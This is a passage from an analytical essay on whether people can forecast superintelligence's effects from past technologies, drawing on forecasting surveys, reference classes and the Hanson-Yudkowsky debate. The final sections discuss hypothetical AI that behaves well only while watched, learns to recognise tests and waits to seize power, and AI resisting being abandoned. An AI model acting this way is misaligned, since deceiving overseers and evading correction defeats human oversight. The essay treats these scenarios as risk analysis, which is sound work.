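Failures like these influenced later forecasts. Murphy and colleagues quote panelists who doubted what company leaders say, citing Elon Musk's repeated promises about driverless cars and a prediction by the head of Anthropic that AI would soon write 90% of code. This doubt may have been sensible for questions about how widely people will use AI, but it was a poor guide for the Millennium problems, because AI can write a proof without waiting for regulators, factories or customers.

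### Why good forecasts of capabilities don't carry over to effects

In the AI Digest survey, the same people forecast both AI's test scores and its effects. Their forecasts of the scores were mostly close. Although they were unusually optimistic about how fast AI would improve, they expected only about half as much revenue as AI companies earned. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

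The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars used an outdated estimate for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the combined figure was about 6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from 6.4 billion would give only 19.2 billion, far below the actual 30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that people had worse data on effects than on test scores, so better records might improve later forecasts.

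*What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, shows a similar pattern. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that Kokotajlo was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. He foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents that work in teams. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological versions, and AI that changed people's political opinions, none of which happened to the extent he described. Nardo chose these examples from one unusually successful forecaster, so they illustrate the difference but are weak evidence of its size.

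Extending past trends works for predicting AI test scores because researchers measure them often and companies keep working to raise them. There are fewer measurements of AI's effects on society, and the people whose choices shape those effects may act differently once they hear a forecast. For example, a government that expects mass unemployment may act to prevent it. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on capabilities without needing the knowledge of politics, business and culture that predicting effects requires.

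Even a correct forecast of the Riemann proof would have been little help in predicting its effects. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to understand the ideas in its 17 million lines of code, and Häggström says nobody knows what will be left for them to do. Williams thinks the kind of ability behind the proof might soon speed up AI research, or might extend little beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. In the second case, a system able to solve the hardest problems would still struggle to plan a wedding.

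## Whether past technologies are a guide to superintelligence

People can tell little about a system's effects from its abilities, so they often look to earlier technologies. The second premise of the argument from poor transfer is that earlier technologies are no guide to superintelligence, because superintelligence would be unlike every familiar case in the respects that matter. Critics of the premise need a past case that is similar enough, and the several they have suggested lead to very different predictions.

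### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one. Suppose a fifty-year-old man has a lung disease. In his town, 10% of men his age die within ten years, and so do 30% of people with the disease. He belongs to both classes, but neither figure gives the death rate among fifty-year-old men with the disease.

A narrower class seems better because its members are more like him, but it also has fewer members. If the true rate in a class is 30%, the rate in a sample of $n$ people will typically be wrong by about

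$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}},$$

which is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 people and 14 points for ten. If the forecaster keeps adding facts about the man, he eventually becomes the only member of the class, and there is no record to learn from.

The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it affects all the main accounts of probability, though many philosophers have thought it affects only the one that defines probability as how often something happens within a class. In his view, conditional probability is the basic kind, so a man can have one chance of dying given his age and another given his disease without the two conflicting. A company selling him life insurance still has to decide which to use.

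### Why reference classes work for bridges

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a school textbook with a team in Israel. The members expected to finish in about two more years, but the book took eight. After they made this forecast, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had not thought of these teams when making his own forecast, much as Gick and Holyoak's students did not think of the fortress story.

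Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned this lesson into a procedure in 1979. A forecaster chooses a reference class of similar cases, finds out how they turned out, and moves their own estimate towards the class average. The less reliable such estimates have been, the further the estimate should move. Psychologists call a prediction from similar cases the outside view, and one from the details of the case the inside view.

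Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied the method to public works. He and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, railways cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. In his 2004 guidance for the British government, he therefore advised planners to add 23% to the estimate for a bridge for an even chance of staying within budget, or 55% for an 80% chance.

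Reference class forecasting works because there are many past projects with known costs, and planners keep underestimating for much the same reasons. Choosing the wrong class also does limited harm. Someone who compares a railway with past road projects will expect a 20% cost overrun instead of 45%, which is still more accurate than the original estimate.

### Four classes for superintelligence

With superintelligence, a different class can give the opposite prediction. The table shows what four comparisons suggest.

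| Past case | What happened | What it suggests about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | American factories took about four decades to gain much from it | Large benefits that arrive slowly, as companies reorganise |
| Nuclear weapons | A few states built them, and none has used them in war since 1945 | Power for a few states, which deter each other |
| Agriculture | Growth became far faster, and farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers | Much faster growth, and heavy losses for groups that don't adopt it |
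| The appearance of humans | One species gained control over the future of many others | People lose control of their own future |

A forecaster who can't choose between these could combine them. If $w_i$ is the weight given to class $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance of some outcome according to that class, the combined forecast is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that people lose control of their future as 1% based on electricity, 5% based on nuclear weapons, 5% based on agriculture and 90% based on the appearance of humans. Weighting these estimates 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives a combined forecast of about 12%, while weighting them 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% gives about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people who agree on every historical fact can still disagree greatly about superintelligence. Records of earlier forecasts can show which weights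 work best for bridges, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts how to make such predictions. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The two agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI doing this at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

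Hanson relied on the history of economic growth, which he had set out that June in *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum. He used population as a measure of the size of the hunter-gatherer economy.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
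| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

If machine intelligence speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson wrote "a week to a month", which is faster than these figures suggest.) This is an outside view, but it implies enormous change.

It also rests on only two increases in the speed of growth, and Hanson's date for the next one depends on which era he uses for comparison. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, which suggests that the next increase is already overdue. Animal brains, however, doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and on that comparison Hanson expected the increase around 2075. He thought it would be foolish either to be confident that the patterns will continue or to ignore them. During the debate,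 he put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide when a new case has the same kinds of causes as many earlier ones. He also accepted that people can sometimes calculate an outcome nobody has seen. For example, engineers could work out a moon rocket's path before launching one, because they could predict each part precisely. He thought neither method would work for an AI that improves itself. For such an AI, he recommended thinking about causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

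Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that growth, so he saw no reason to expect the same rate once machines do the engineering. If those machines think a million times as fast as we do, they will do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. He concluded that progress should speed up, but he didn't say by how much.

That caution was sensible, because thinking is only part of the work. Suppose engineers spend 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for experiments and machines. If only the thinking becomes a million times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

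$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10.$$

If they spend half of the time waiting, it becomes only twice as fast. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds in both cases, but the effects on society could be very different.

### Who decides what counts as similar

Hanson rejected the idea that he was using shallow analogies while Yudkowsky studied deep causes. He argued that every comparison leaves out some details, and that which details matter depends on the question. A hammer's colour, for example, matters to someone hanging it on a wall but not to someone carrying it. To predict the effects of AI, he preferred concepts that economists had tested for decades on innovation and growth. He thought Yudkowsky relied too much on his own concepts, which few others had tested.

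Yudkowsky replied that people need some idea of causes before they can decide which cases belong together. Hanson had grouped farming, industry and future AI because he thought each had brought or would bring a sudden increase in growth, and Yudkowsky thought this nearly assumed the conclusion. They disagreed about which similarities are structural, in the sense used for the fortress and the tumour, and growth figures alone can't settle that.

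Hanson also suggested a closer precedent for tools that improve themselves. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated video conferencing, linked documents and the first computer mouse the public had seen. But the team never became extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, so a small group is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. The comparison astonished Yudkowsky, who thought that each improvement to Engelbart's tools fed into the next less strongly than it would in a self-improving AI.

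Yudkowsky preferred to compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, though only in size. Nothing before the first self-copying molecule had behaved like it, so no earlier event could have shown what would follow. Someone who understood atoms could in principle have worked it out, but Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have foreseen amoebas or birds. So even on his account, reasoning about causes may be possible in cases where people are very unlikely to do it well.

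Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky correctly predicted how AI would develop. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into computers first, while Yudkowsky thought directly written programs were more likely. Today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of data. Several companies have advanced at similar speeds, as Hanson might have expected, but this doesn't show what would happen if an AI could improve itself with little human help.

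### Yudkowsky's complaint about the outside view

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) objected to people who name a reference class and then treat further argument as unnecessary. He accepted the experiments behind the outside view. In one, people who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail only made people more optimistic.

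These experiments show that people should distrust their plans for shopping and homework. Yudkowsky argued that they don't justify ignoring arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. The rule that the outside view is better comes from familiar cases, so applying it to superintelligence is itself far transfer.

He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that supports its view. One blogger had put an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming. The blogger thought such beliefs had never come true. Hanson put it in the same class as farming and industry, and Yudkowsky would have put it with the origin of life. After the event, whoever was right could say it had obviously resembled their example.

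Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, because he had spent far more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He described the inside and outside views as two ends of a range, where outside views use more visible features whose value people widely recognise, and inside views use more hidden features and longer chains of reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that expecting someone's evidence to be weak is not the same as refusing to hear it.

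Yudkowsky is right that naming a class shouldn't end the discussion. But his own method has very little record of success, and in 2008 he couldn't think of a historical case in which it had contradicted a trend and proved correct. Frisch and Peierls's prediction of the atomic bomb is perhaps the best candidate, since nothing in the history of explosives suggested such a weapon. However, they could use physics that others had measured in laboratories, so their problem was more like the moon rocket than like superintelligence.

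### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known current defenders of using past technologies as a guide to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, as people find uses for it and organisations adapt. One of their main precedents is the slow electrification of factories. Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean that it will have little effect, because they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

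"AI as Normal Technology" also draws on AI's own history. It discusses about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer systems are harder to check for safety. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

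The AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these precedents come from the most cautious users. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train its doctors, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot for advice. In one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in another the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thinks AI spreads easily because it is general and can fit into existing work much as a human assistant would.

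These surveys are weaker evidence against the electrical precedent than they seem. Factories also had electric motors long before they reorganised to make good use of them, and a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a letter may be at the same early stage. The group's stronger argument is that AI companies will be the most important users. These companies face little regulation, know the technology well, and could use it to build better AI long before most hospitals or factories have adapted. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy but wrong about AI companies, which matter most for superintelligence.

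The AI Futures Project also draws on the early days of the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extended the rapid rise in infections, from "base-raters", who expected things to stay near normal because the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. The base-raters were wrong partly because they compared the pandemic with ordinary times, when they could also have compared it with past pandemics, a much more alarming precedent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a critic could pick a different example, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

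Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a precedent to predict how fast companies will adopt AI. But they argue that the risk of catastrophe from AI has no useful reference class, and that estimates of its probability are therefore personal judgements. These positions are consistent, because a technology can have good precedents for one question and none for another. A lack of precedents is no reason, however, to think the risk is low.

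*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't put AI in the same class as earlier technologies, because the pace of a change doesn't determine what kind of change it is.

Even if AI is a normal technology, its effects may still be hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the social effects of cars and social media were hard to predict because they came from complex interactions between technology and people. They say that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not happen. Someone could therefore reject the second premise and still expect people to misjudge superintelligence, because they have misjudged many normal technologies.

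### Whether the claim of novelty can be wrong

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that people who fear superintelligence can dismiss any precedent by saying that AI is different. When told that governments have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they can reply that a superintelligence would be far more capable and less like us. They can also answer the claim that a shortage of computing power will slow AI's improvement by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round it.

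The essay calls this premise "self-sealing", meaning that no evidence can count against it. Superintelligence lies outside every reference class, its intelligence can supposedly overcome any obstacle, and nobody has described it precisely enough to rule out any difference from past technologies that an argument needs. The essay suggests this is why well-informed people can estimate the risk of disaster at anywhere from 1% to 50%. It also notes that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predicting a new kind of system by argument alone should be harder still.

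An AI agent that calls itself Luci, and that declared its own stake in the question, replied that the objection applies equally to the claim that AI is relevantly the same as earlier cases. Nobody has tested whether the history of coerced populations is a guide to superintelligence either. On this view, both sides should be much less certain.

This reply is right about confident claims on either side. But people can make the claim of novelty testable by naming a particular difference and what should follow from it. For example, someone might predict that AI systems will soon do most AI research and that progress will then become several times as fast. If AI systems do most of the research and the pace of progress stays the same, that prediction was wrong. The essay's criticism is fair when people say "AI is different" without any such detail, and also when others reply that "people always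 say that".

A human commenter gave another reason to take specific differences seriously. Electricity, television and telephones did not take over all human mental work, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because those technologies never had a clear way to do it. The same commenter thought that past technologies were still a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy.

### How experts rank AI against past technologies

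The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked its members to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans.

In 2025 the median expert expected AI to be a technology of the century, according to results quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Experts gave a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, and a 15% chance that it would be no more than a "technology of the year" like the video recorder. Murphy and colleagues report that members of the public gave only a 22% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium.

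The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The table shows the average level expected by those who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The share of these experts who chose the century level as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer. In the full 2026 survey, experts gave on average a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10.

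The averages can make the forecasts seem more moderate than they are. On the Richter scale for earthquakes, each step means ten times as much movement of the ground. If each step on Silver's scale also meant ten times the impact, and level 8 counted as 1, the experts' expected impact would be about

$$0.35 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 10 + 0.11 \times 100 \approx 13.8.$$

The 11% chance of level 10 would then account for about 80% of the total. Nobody has shown that the steps are this large. But if they are close to that, the possibility of an impact like that of the rise of humans matters more to the forecast than the possibility of one like electricity's, even though experts think it less likely.

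The rankings also concern only the size of AI's impact, so an expert who places AI beside electricity may still expect it to work very differently.

### Which features produced the effects

To judge whether a past technology is a good precedent, people need to know which of its features caused its effects and whether superintelligence would share those features. Electricity's benefits came slowly mainly because factory owners had to replace buildings and change how people worked. A superintelligence could plan a new factory quickly, but someone or something would still have to build it. Its benefits should therefore also be delayed in work that depends on buildings, machines or permits, but much less in software and mathematics.

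Nuclear weapons stayed in few hands partly because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in secret. Developing advanced AI also takes huge numbers of scarce computer chips. But anyone who steals a finished system can copy it as a file, though they still need chips to run it. Nuclear deterrence has depended on leaders who want their countries to survive, so it is a poor guide to an AI that acts on its own aims.

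Whether one group pulls far ahead depends partly on how easily others can copy it. In 2008, Hanson noted that the first form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any rivals, while farming and industry left much smaller gaps between leaders and followers. He thought the gaps shrank mainly because useful information had begun to leak more easily between competitors. Yudkowsky agreed that this matters, but added that an AI might use each improvement to reach the next one faster. Farming might therefore be a better guide to superintelligence than the origin of life, but only if rivals can learn quickly from the first superintelligence.

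Farming is also a precedent for a change that people can't easily undo. Hunting and gathering supported about 4 million people, according to estimates in IEEE Spectrum. Once farming fed a much larger population, most people would have starved if they had gone back to hunting and gathering. People could come to depend on superintelligence in a similar way, but unlike a crop, an AI with aims of its own might also resist their attempts to abandon it.

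Replacing human thought is the feature of superintelligence with the weakest precedent. Earlier machines took over some tasks and made others more valuable. In the 1920s the car industry lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of machinists and designers. Hanson pointed out that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so replacing human labour would affect the economy far more than improving any one industry. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what would be left for people to do. When machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to work that used their brains. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at almost all of that work too.

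Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them, and owners of land or companies could become very rich. But no past technology shows what happens when people are no longer the best at thinking, planning and inventing. The closest case is the appearance of humans, which left other animals living alongside a far more intelligent species. That case still differs greatly, because chimpanzees did not design humans and had no chance to influence what humans would want.

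## What poor transfer does and does not imply about superintelligence

The argument from poor transfer has three premises: people carry lessons poorly to unlike cases, superintelligence is unlike every familiar case, and nothing makes up for this. If all three are true, people's judgement of superintelligence is unreliable. The argument's conclusion, that their judgement will probably be wrong, is a stronger claim.

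How strongly poor transfer suggests that a judgement is wrong depends on the question. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only one time in ten when there are ten possible answers. Frisch and Peierls were badly wrong about the critical mass of uranium but right that an aeroplane could carry the bomb. So poor transfer is a good reason to expect mistakes in a detailed forecast, such as one of wages ten years after superintelligence arrives, but a weaker reason to expect mistakes about whether wages will change much at all.

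### Which way people would be wrong

If poor transfer leads people to misjudge superintelligence, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is more dangerous than they think. A person who fails to apply an old lesson still has to judge the new case somehow, and whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger depends on what they rely on instead.

Many people probably fall back on expecting life to go on much as before. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes doing this himself. He took seriously the argument that AI could be catastrophic, but at a gut level he still expected normality. He compares this with young men going off to war, who might have said, if asked, that the trenches would be very unpleasant, but whom the reality still shocked.

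Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, suggests that people expect little change partly because hardly any living American has experienced radical technological change. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, calls "things continue roughly as they were" a reasonable default for most questions, but says it fails when there is no relevant historical comparison. Individuals couldn't beat this default in the 2022 forecasting tournament. If superintelligence has large effects, people who expect no change will underestimate them, whether those effects are cured diseases or disasters.

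Others assume that a superintelligence would have human motives, and the direction of their mistake depends on the kind of human they have in mind. Someone who pictures a tyrant will expect it to want power for its own sake, while someone who pictures a kindly doctor will expect it to care about its patients. People's mixed errors about GPT-4o's choices showed that such projection needn't make them consistently too trusting or too suspicious.

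Fiction can also make people overestimate or underestimate a danger. A film in which a computer works well and harms nobody has little plot, so films may make disaster seem more likely than it is. But fiction can also make a danger easy to dismiss. When someone first told Carlsmith about the risk from AI, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later noticed that he had also wrongly assumed that the real future couldn't resemble anything in science fiction, because it isn't science fiction. As a result, he hadn't imagined that people would one day simply talk to a capable AI, although he had already talked to Apple's voice assistant Siri. Burden and colleagues (2023) argue that the risks from AI are far greater than those in cautionary tales such as *Frankenstein*, so even someone who takes the stories seriously could underestimate the danger.

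Cowen and Carlsmith disagree about which mistake is more common. Cowen thinks that people who argue about AI at length become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed society would keep functioning. Carlsmith thinks that people are too calm about AI that still seems distant, and that they become more worried when they meet a better AI, even one they had predicted. Both could be right about different people, since few members of the public have spent years arguing about AI. But neither measured how common these mistakes are.

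Most forecasters have underestimated AI's recent progress. This is relevant evidence that people will underestimate superintelligence, but it comes from scoring forecasts, not from the experiments on transfer. It also concerns AI's capabilities more than its effects. In the AI Digest survey, for example, people overestimated how concerned the public would be about technology.

### Optimists and pessimists both extrapolate

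If people extrapolate badly beyond their experience, that is a reason to doubt the judgement of both those who expect superintelligence to cause catastrophe and those who expect it to change little. Those who expect little change extrapolate from past inventions, none of which destroyed humanity. Those who expect catastrophe rely on an argument about what very capable systems would do, or extrapolate from cases in which one species displaced another.

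Cowen thinks nobody, optimists included, can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, citing the printing press as an example. He calls for "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and he considers catastrophe only a distant possibility. He concludes that people should go ahead with AI.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, research or converts to their religion, and give the destruction of humanity a 1% chance because it is only one item on the list. Adding another hundred harmless possibilities would then halve the estimate, which is absurd, because the length of the list depends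 only on how inventive the person writing it is.

That is a good objection to treating catastrophe as unlikely because it is one scenario among many, but Cowen also has a separate argument. He thinks stability is ending anyway and that stopping AI would bring its own unknown risks, including the loss of AI's help with other dangers. If so, both paths are uncertain, and uncertainty about AI isn't enough to rule out either. Cowen still needs a reason to prefer going ahead, and any such reason is itself a judgement about the effects of AI.

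One way to choose between the sides is to trust whoever has forecast best so far. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* argues that the people who correctly predicted AI's recent progress are also the ones worried about controlling it, because they are building the systems. The 2022 tournament doesn't support the general idea that better forecasters are more worried, since participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. But most of the scored questions weren't about AI, and the result is weak evidence about the small group of people who build the leading systems. Those people may know more than others, but they also chose to work on AI and may have had unusual views about it from the start.

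More evidence will come when the tournament's questions about 2030 have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views of long-term risk. On one question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

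Carlsmith offers a test that people on both sides can apply to themselves now. If someone's beliefs are consistent, the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the probability they hold today. The chance that their probability will one day be $x$ times as high can therefore be at most $1/x$. Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%. If they think this is more likely, their estimate should already be above 1%.

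The test is very demanding for extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad has put the risk at 0.00002%. Anyone who shares that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that they will ever raise it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith himself failed the test in 2021, when he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI capable of causing it would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists ($0.05/0.65$). He soon realised that facing a machine that outdid people at science and strategy would frighten him much more than an 8% risk would warrant, and he more than doubled his estimate. He already had the information he needed, much like the students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think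 to use it.

A person can become more worried without being inconsistent. Suppose someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and that one waterfall in ten is deadly, so their risk of dying is 8%. If a sign that would have ruled out a waterfall fails to appear, the risk rises to 10%. They could have predicted that it would probably rise, but they couldn't consistently have expected it to reach 50%. The test can detect beliefs that don't fit together, but it doesn't show who is right, because someone can be consistent at either 1% or 90%.

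### Applying the argument to itself

The argument from poor transfer relies heavily on experiments with students, but its conclusion is about how whole societies will judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. Applying the findings to that case is itself far transfer, because the two cases differ on nearly all of the nine dimensions in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, including the field of knowledge, the purpose of the task and whether people work alone. If lessons carry over poorly to unlike cases, these findings may also carry over poorly to how societies judge superintelligence.

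A defender can reply that if people can reason well about cases very unlike those they know, the first premise is false and the argument fails. If they can't, the argument isn't trustworthy, but neither is anyone else's confident forecast of superintelligence. This reply supports only the conclusion that nobody has good grounds for confidence, not the claim that people will probably be wrong.

Another, more direct reply is that students in the fortress experiments did far better after a hint. Readers of the argument from poor transfer get more than a hint, because its comparison between students and societies is explicit and they can check where the two differ. But people who compare superintelligence with electricity or nuclear weapons also make their comparisons explicit, so anyone who defends the argument this way has to allow that those comparisons might also work.

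The experiments on AI and the scored forecasts shorten the distance that the argument has to cover.

| Evidence | Who made the judgement | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and word problems | Mostly students, alone, within minutes | Problems with known answers |
| Experiments with AI | Members of the public, mostly alone, in one session | The answers, choices or usefulness of an existing AI |
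| Scored forecasts of AI | Specialists and practised forecasters, some of whom debated each other | Mostly test scores, a few years ahead at most |
| The argument's conclusion | Whole societies, over years | The effects of a superintelligence |

The forecasts involve people and a subject much closer to those in the conclusion, but they don't cover effects on society over decades. The reviews of old futurists do, but for other technologies. A defender of the argument therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which resembles the case of superintelligence only in some respects. This is better than relying on the puzzles alone. But the forecasting record is mixed, with some groups predicting AI test scores almost exactly, so the evidence closest to superintelligence supports a general claim of bad judgement less than the puzzles do.

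### Whether societies do better than individuals

Students in the classic experiments worked alone for a few minutes, and those who did worst had no hints. Public debate about AI has gone on for years and includes specialists who often suggest comparisons to each other.

This should make it much less likely that a useful lesson goes unnoticed. About 20% of students solved the tumour puzzle without a hint. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of seeing a connection, the chance that at least one of them sees it is

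$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

That person can then tell the other nine, and in the experiments a hint was usually enough.

However, the hint in those experiments came from someone who knew the answer. In the debate about superintelligence, people hear comparisons to electricity, nuclear weapons, farming and chimpanzees from others who disagree about which is right. Society has probably noticed the best lesson available, but still has to recognise it among the rest. The experiments provide much less evidence about how well groups do that.

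Some historical cases are discouraging. Yudkowsky describes one in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on projects that allow only one attempt. Starting in 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. Its planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, leaving time to move French troops there. In 1940 the German army, protected by its aircraft, got through quickly, and France fell.

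France had eleven years to prepare, professional soldiers and recent experience against the same enemy. Some war games had even suggested that Germany might be able to come through the Ardennes. Yudkowsky argues that experience was part of the problem because it gave French generals confident but wrong beliefs, which would make this a case of negative transfer by a whole country.

In 1986 engineers warned NASA against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares that decision with decisions about AI, describes NASA's response to the warning as disdainful. The engineers had recognized the danger in time, but other people decided whether to launch.

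These are famous disasters, so they can't show how often societies fail. In a contrary case, specialists raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and other scientists took it seriously enough to calculate whether it could. A society's judgement seems to depend more on whether the people in charge can recognise the right idea and are willing to act on it than on whether anyone has it. Poor transfer in individuals is weak evidence about whether those in charge will do so. Having many people consider a question also helps less when they share assumptions, as AI forecasters often have.

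### Whether weaker AI is good practice

People will have years of experience with weaker systems before a superintelligence exists, but they disagree about whether that experience will prepare them for it or mislead them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the second view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that people can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them. Once it is strong enough, they have to rely on what they learned from those tests, and a failure would leave nobody to try again. The supplement compares this with making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. People could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would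 do with an army.

Researchers could try to make a weak AI believe it has a real chance to seize control. According to the supplement, an AI fooled by this differs from one that can tell real opportunities from false ones. To predict the second AI's behaviour from the first's, researchers need a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable, and they can't test that theory in the conditions that matter most. Machine-learning theory has a similar gap, because data from one domain can't show whether a rule that works there also works in a new domain.

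Some invented numbers show why good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for a chance to take power. A trustworthy one passes a test 99% of the time. The other has good reason to behave while people are watching, so it passes 95% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the AI is trustworthy is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 51\%.$$

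One failed test would lower the probability that the AI is trustworthy from 50% to about 17%. A hundred passes would raise it to about 98%, but only if an untrustworthy AI had an independent 5% chance of failing each test. If it learned to recognise the tests, further passes would provide almost no evidence that it was trustworthy.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay adds examples from engineering, including NASA's Mars Observer probe. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew all the relevant laws of physics. Yudkowsky argues that the change from today's AI to superintelligence will be far greater than the change from a vacuum chamber to space,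 and that researchers understand AI far less than NASA understood its probe.

He also doubts that people can rely on correcting mistakes later. The Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive new software by radio, and in 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could never receive another correction.

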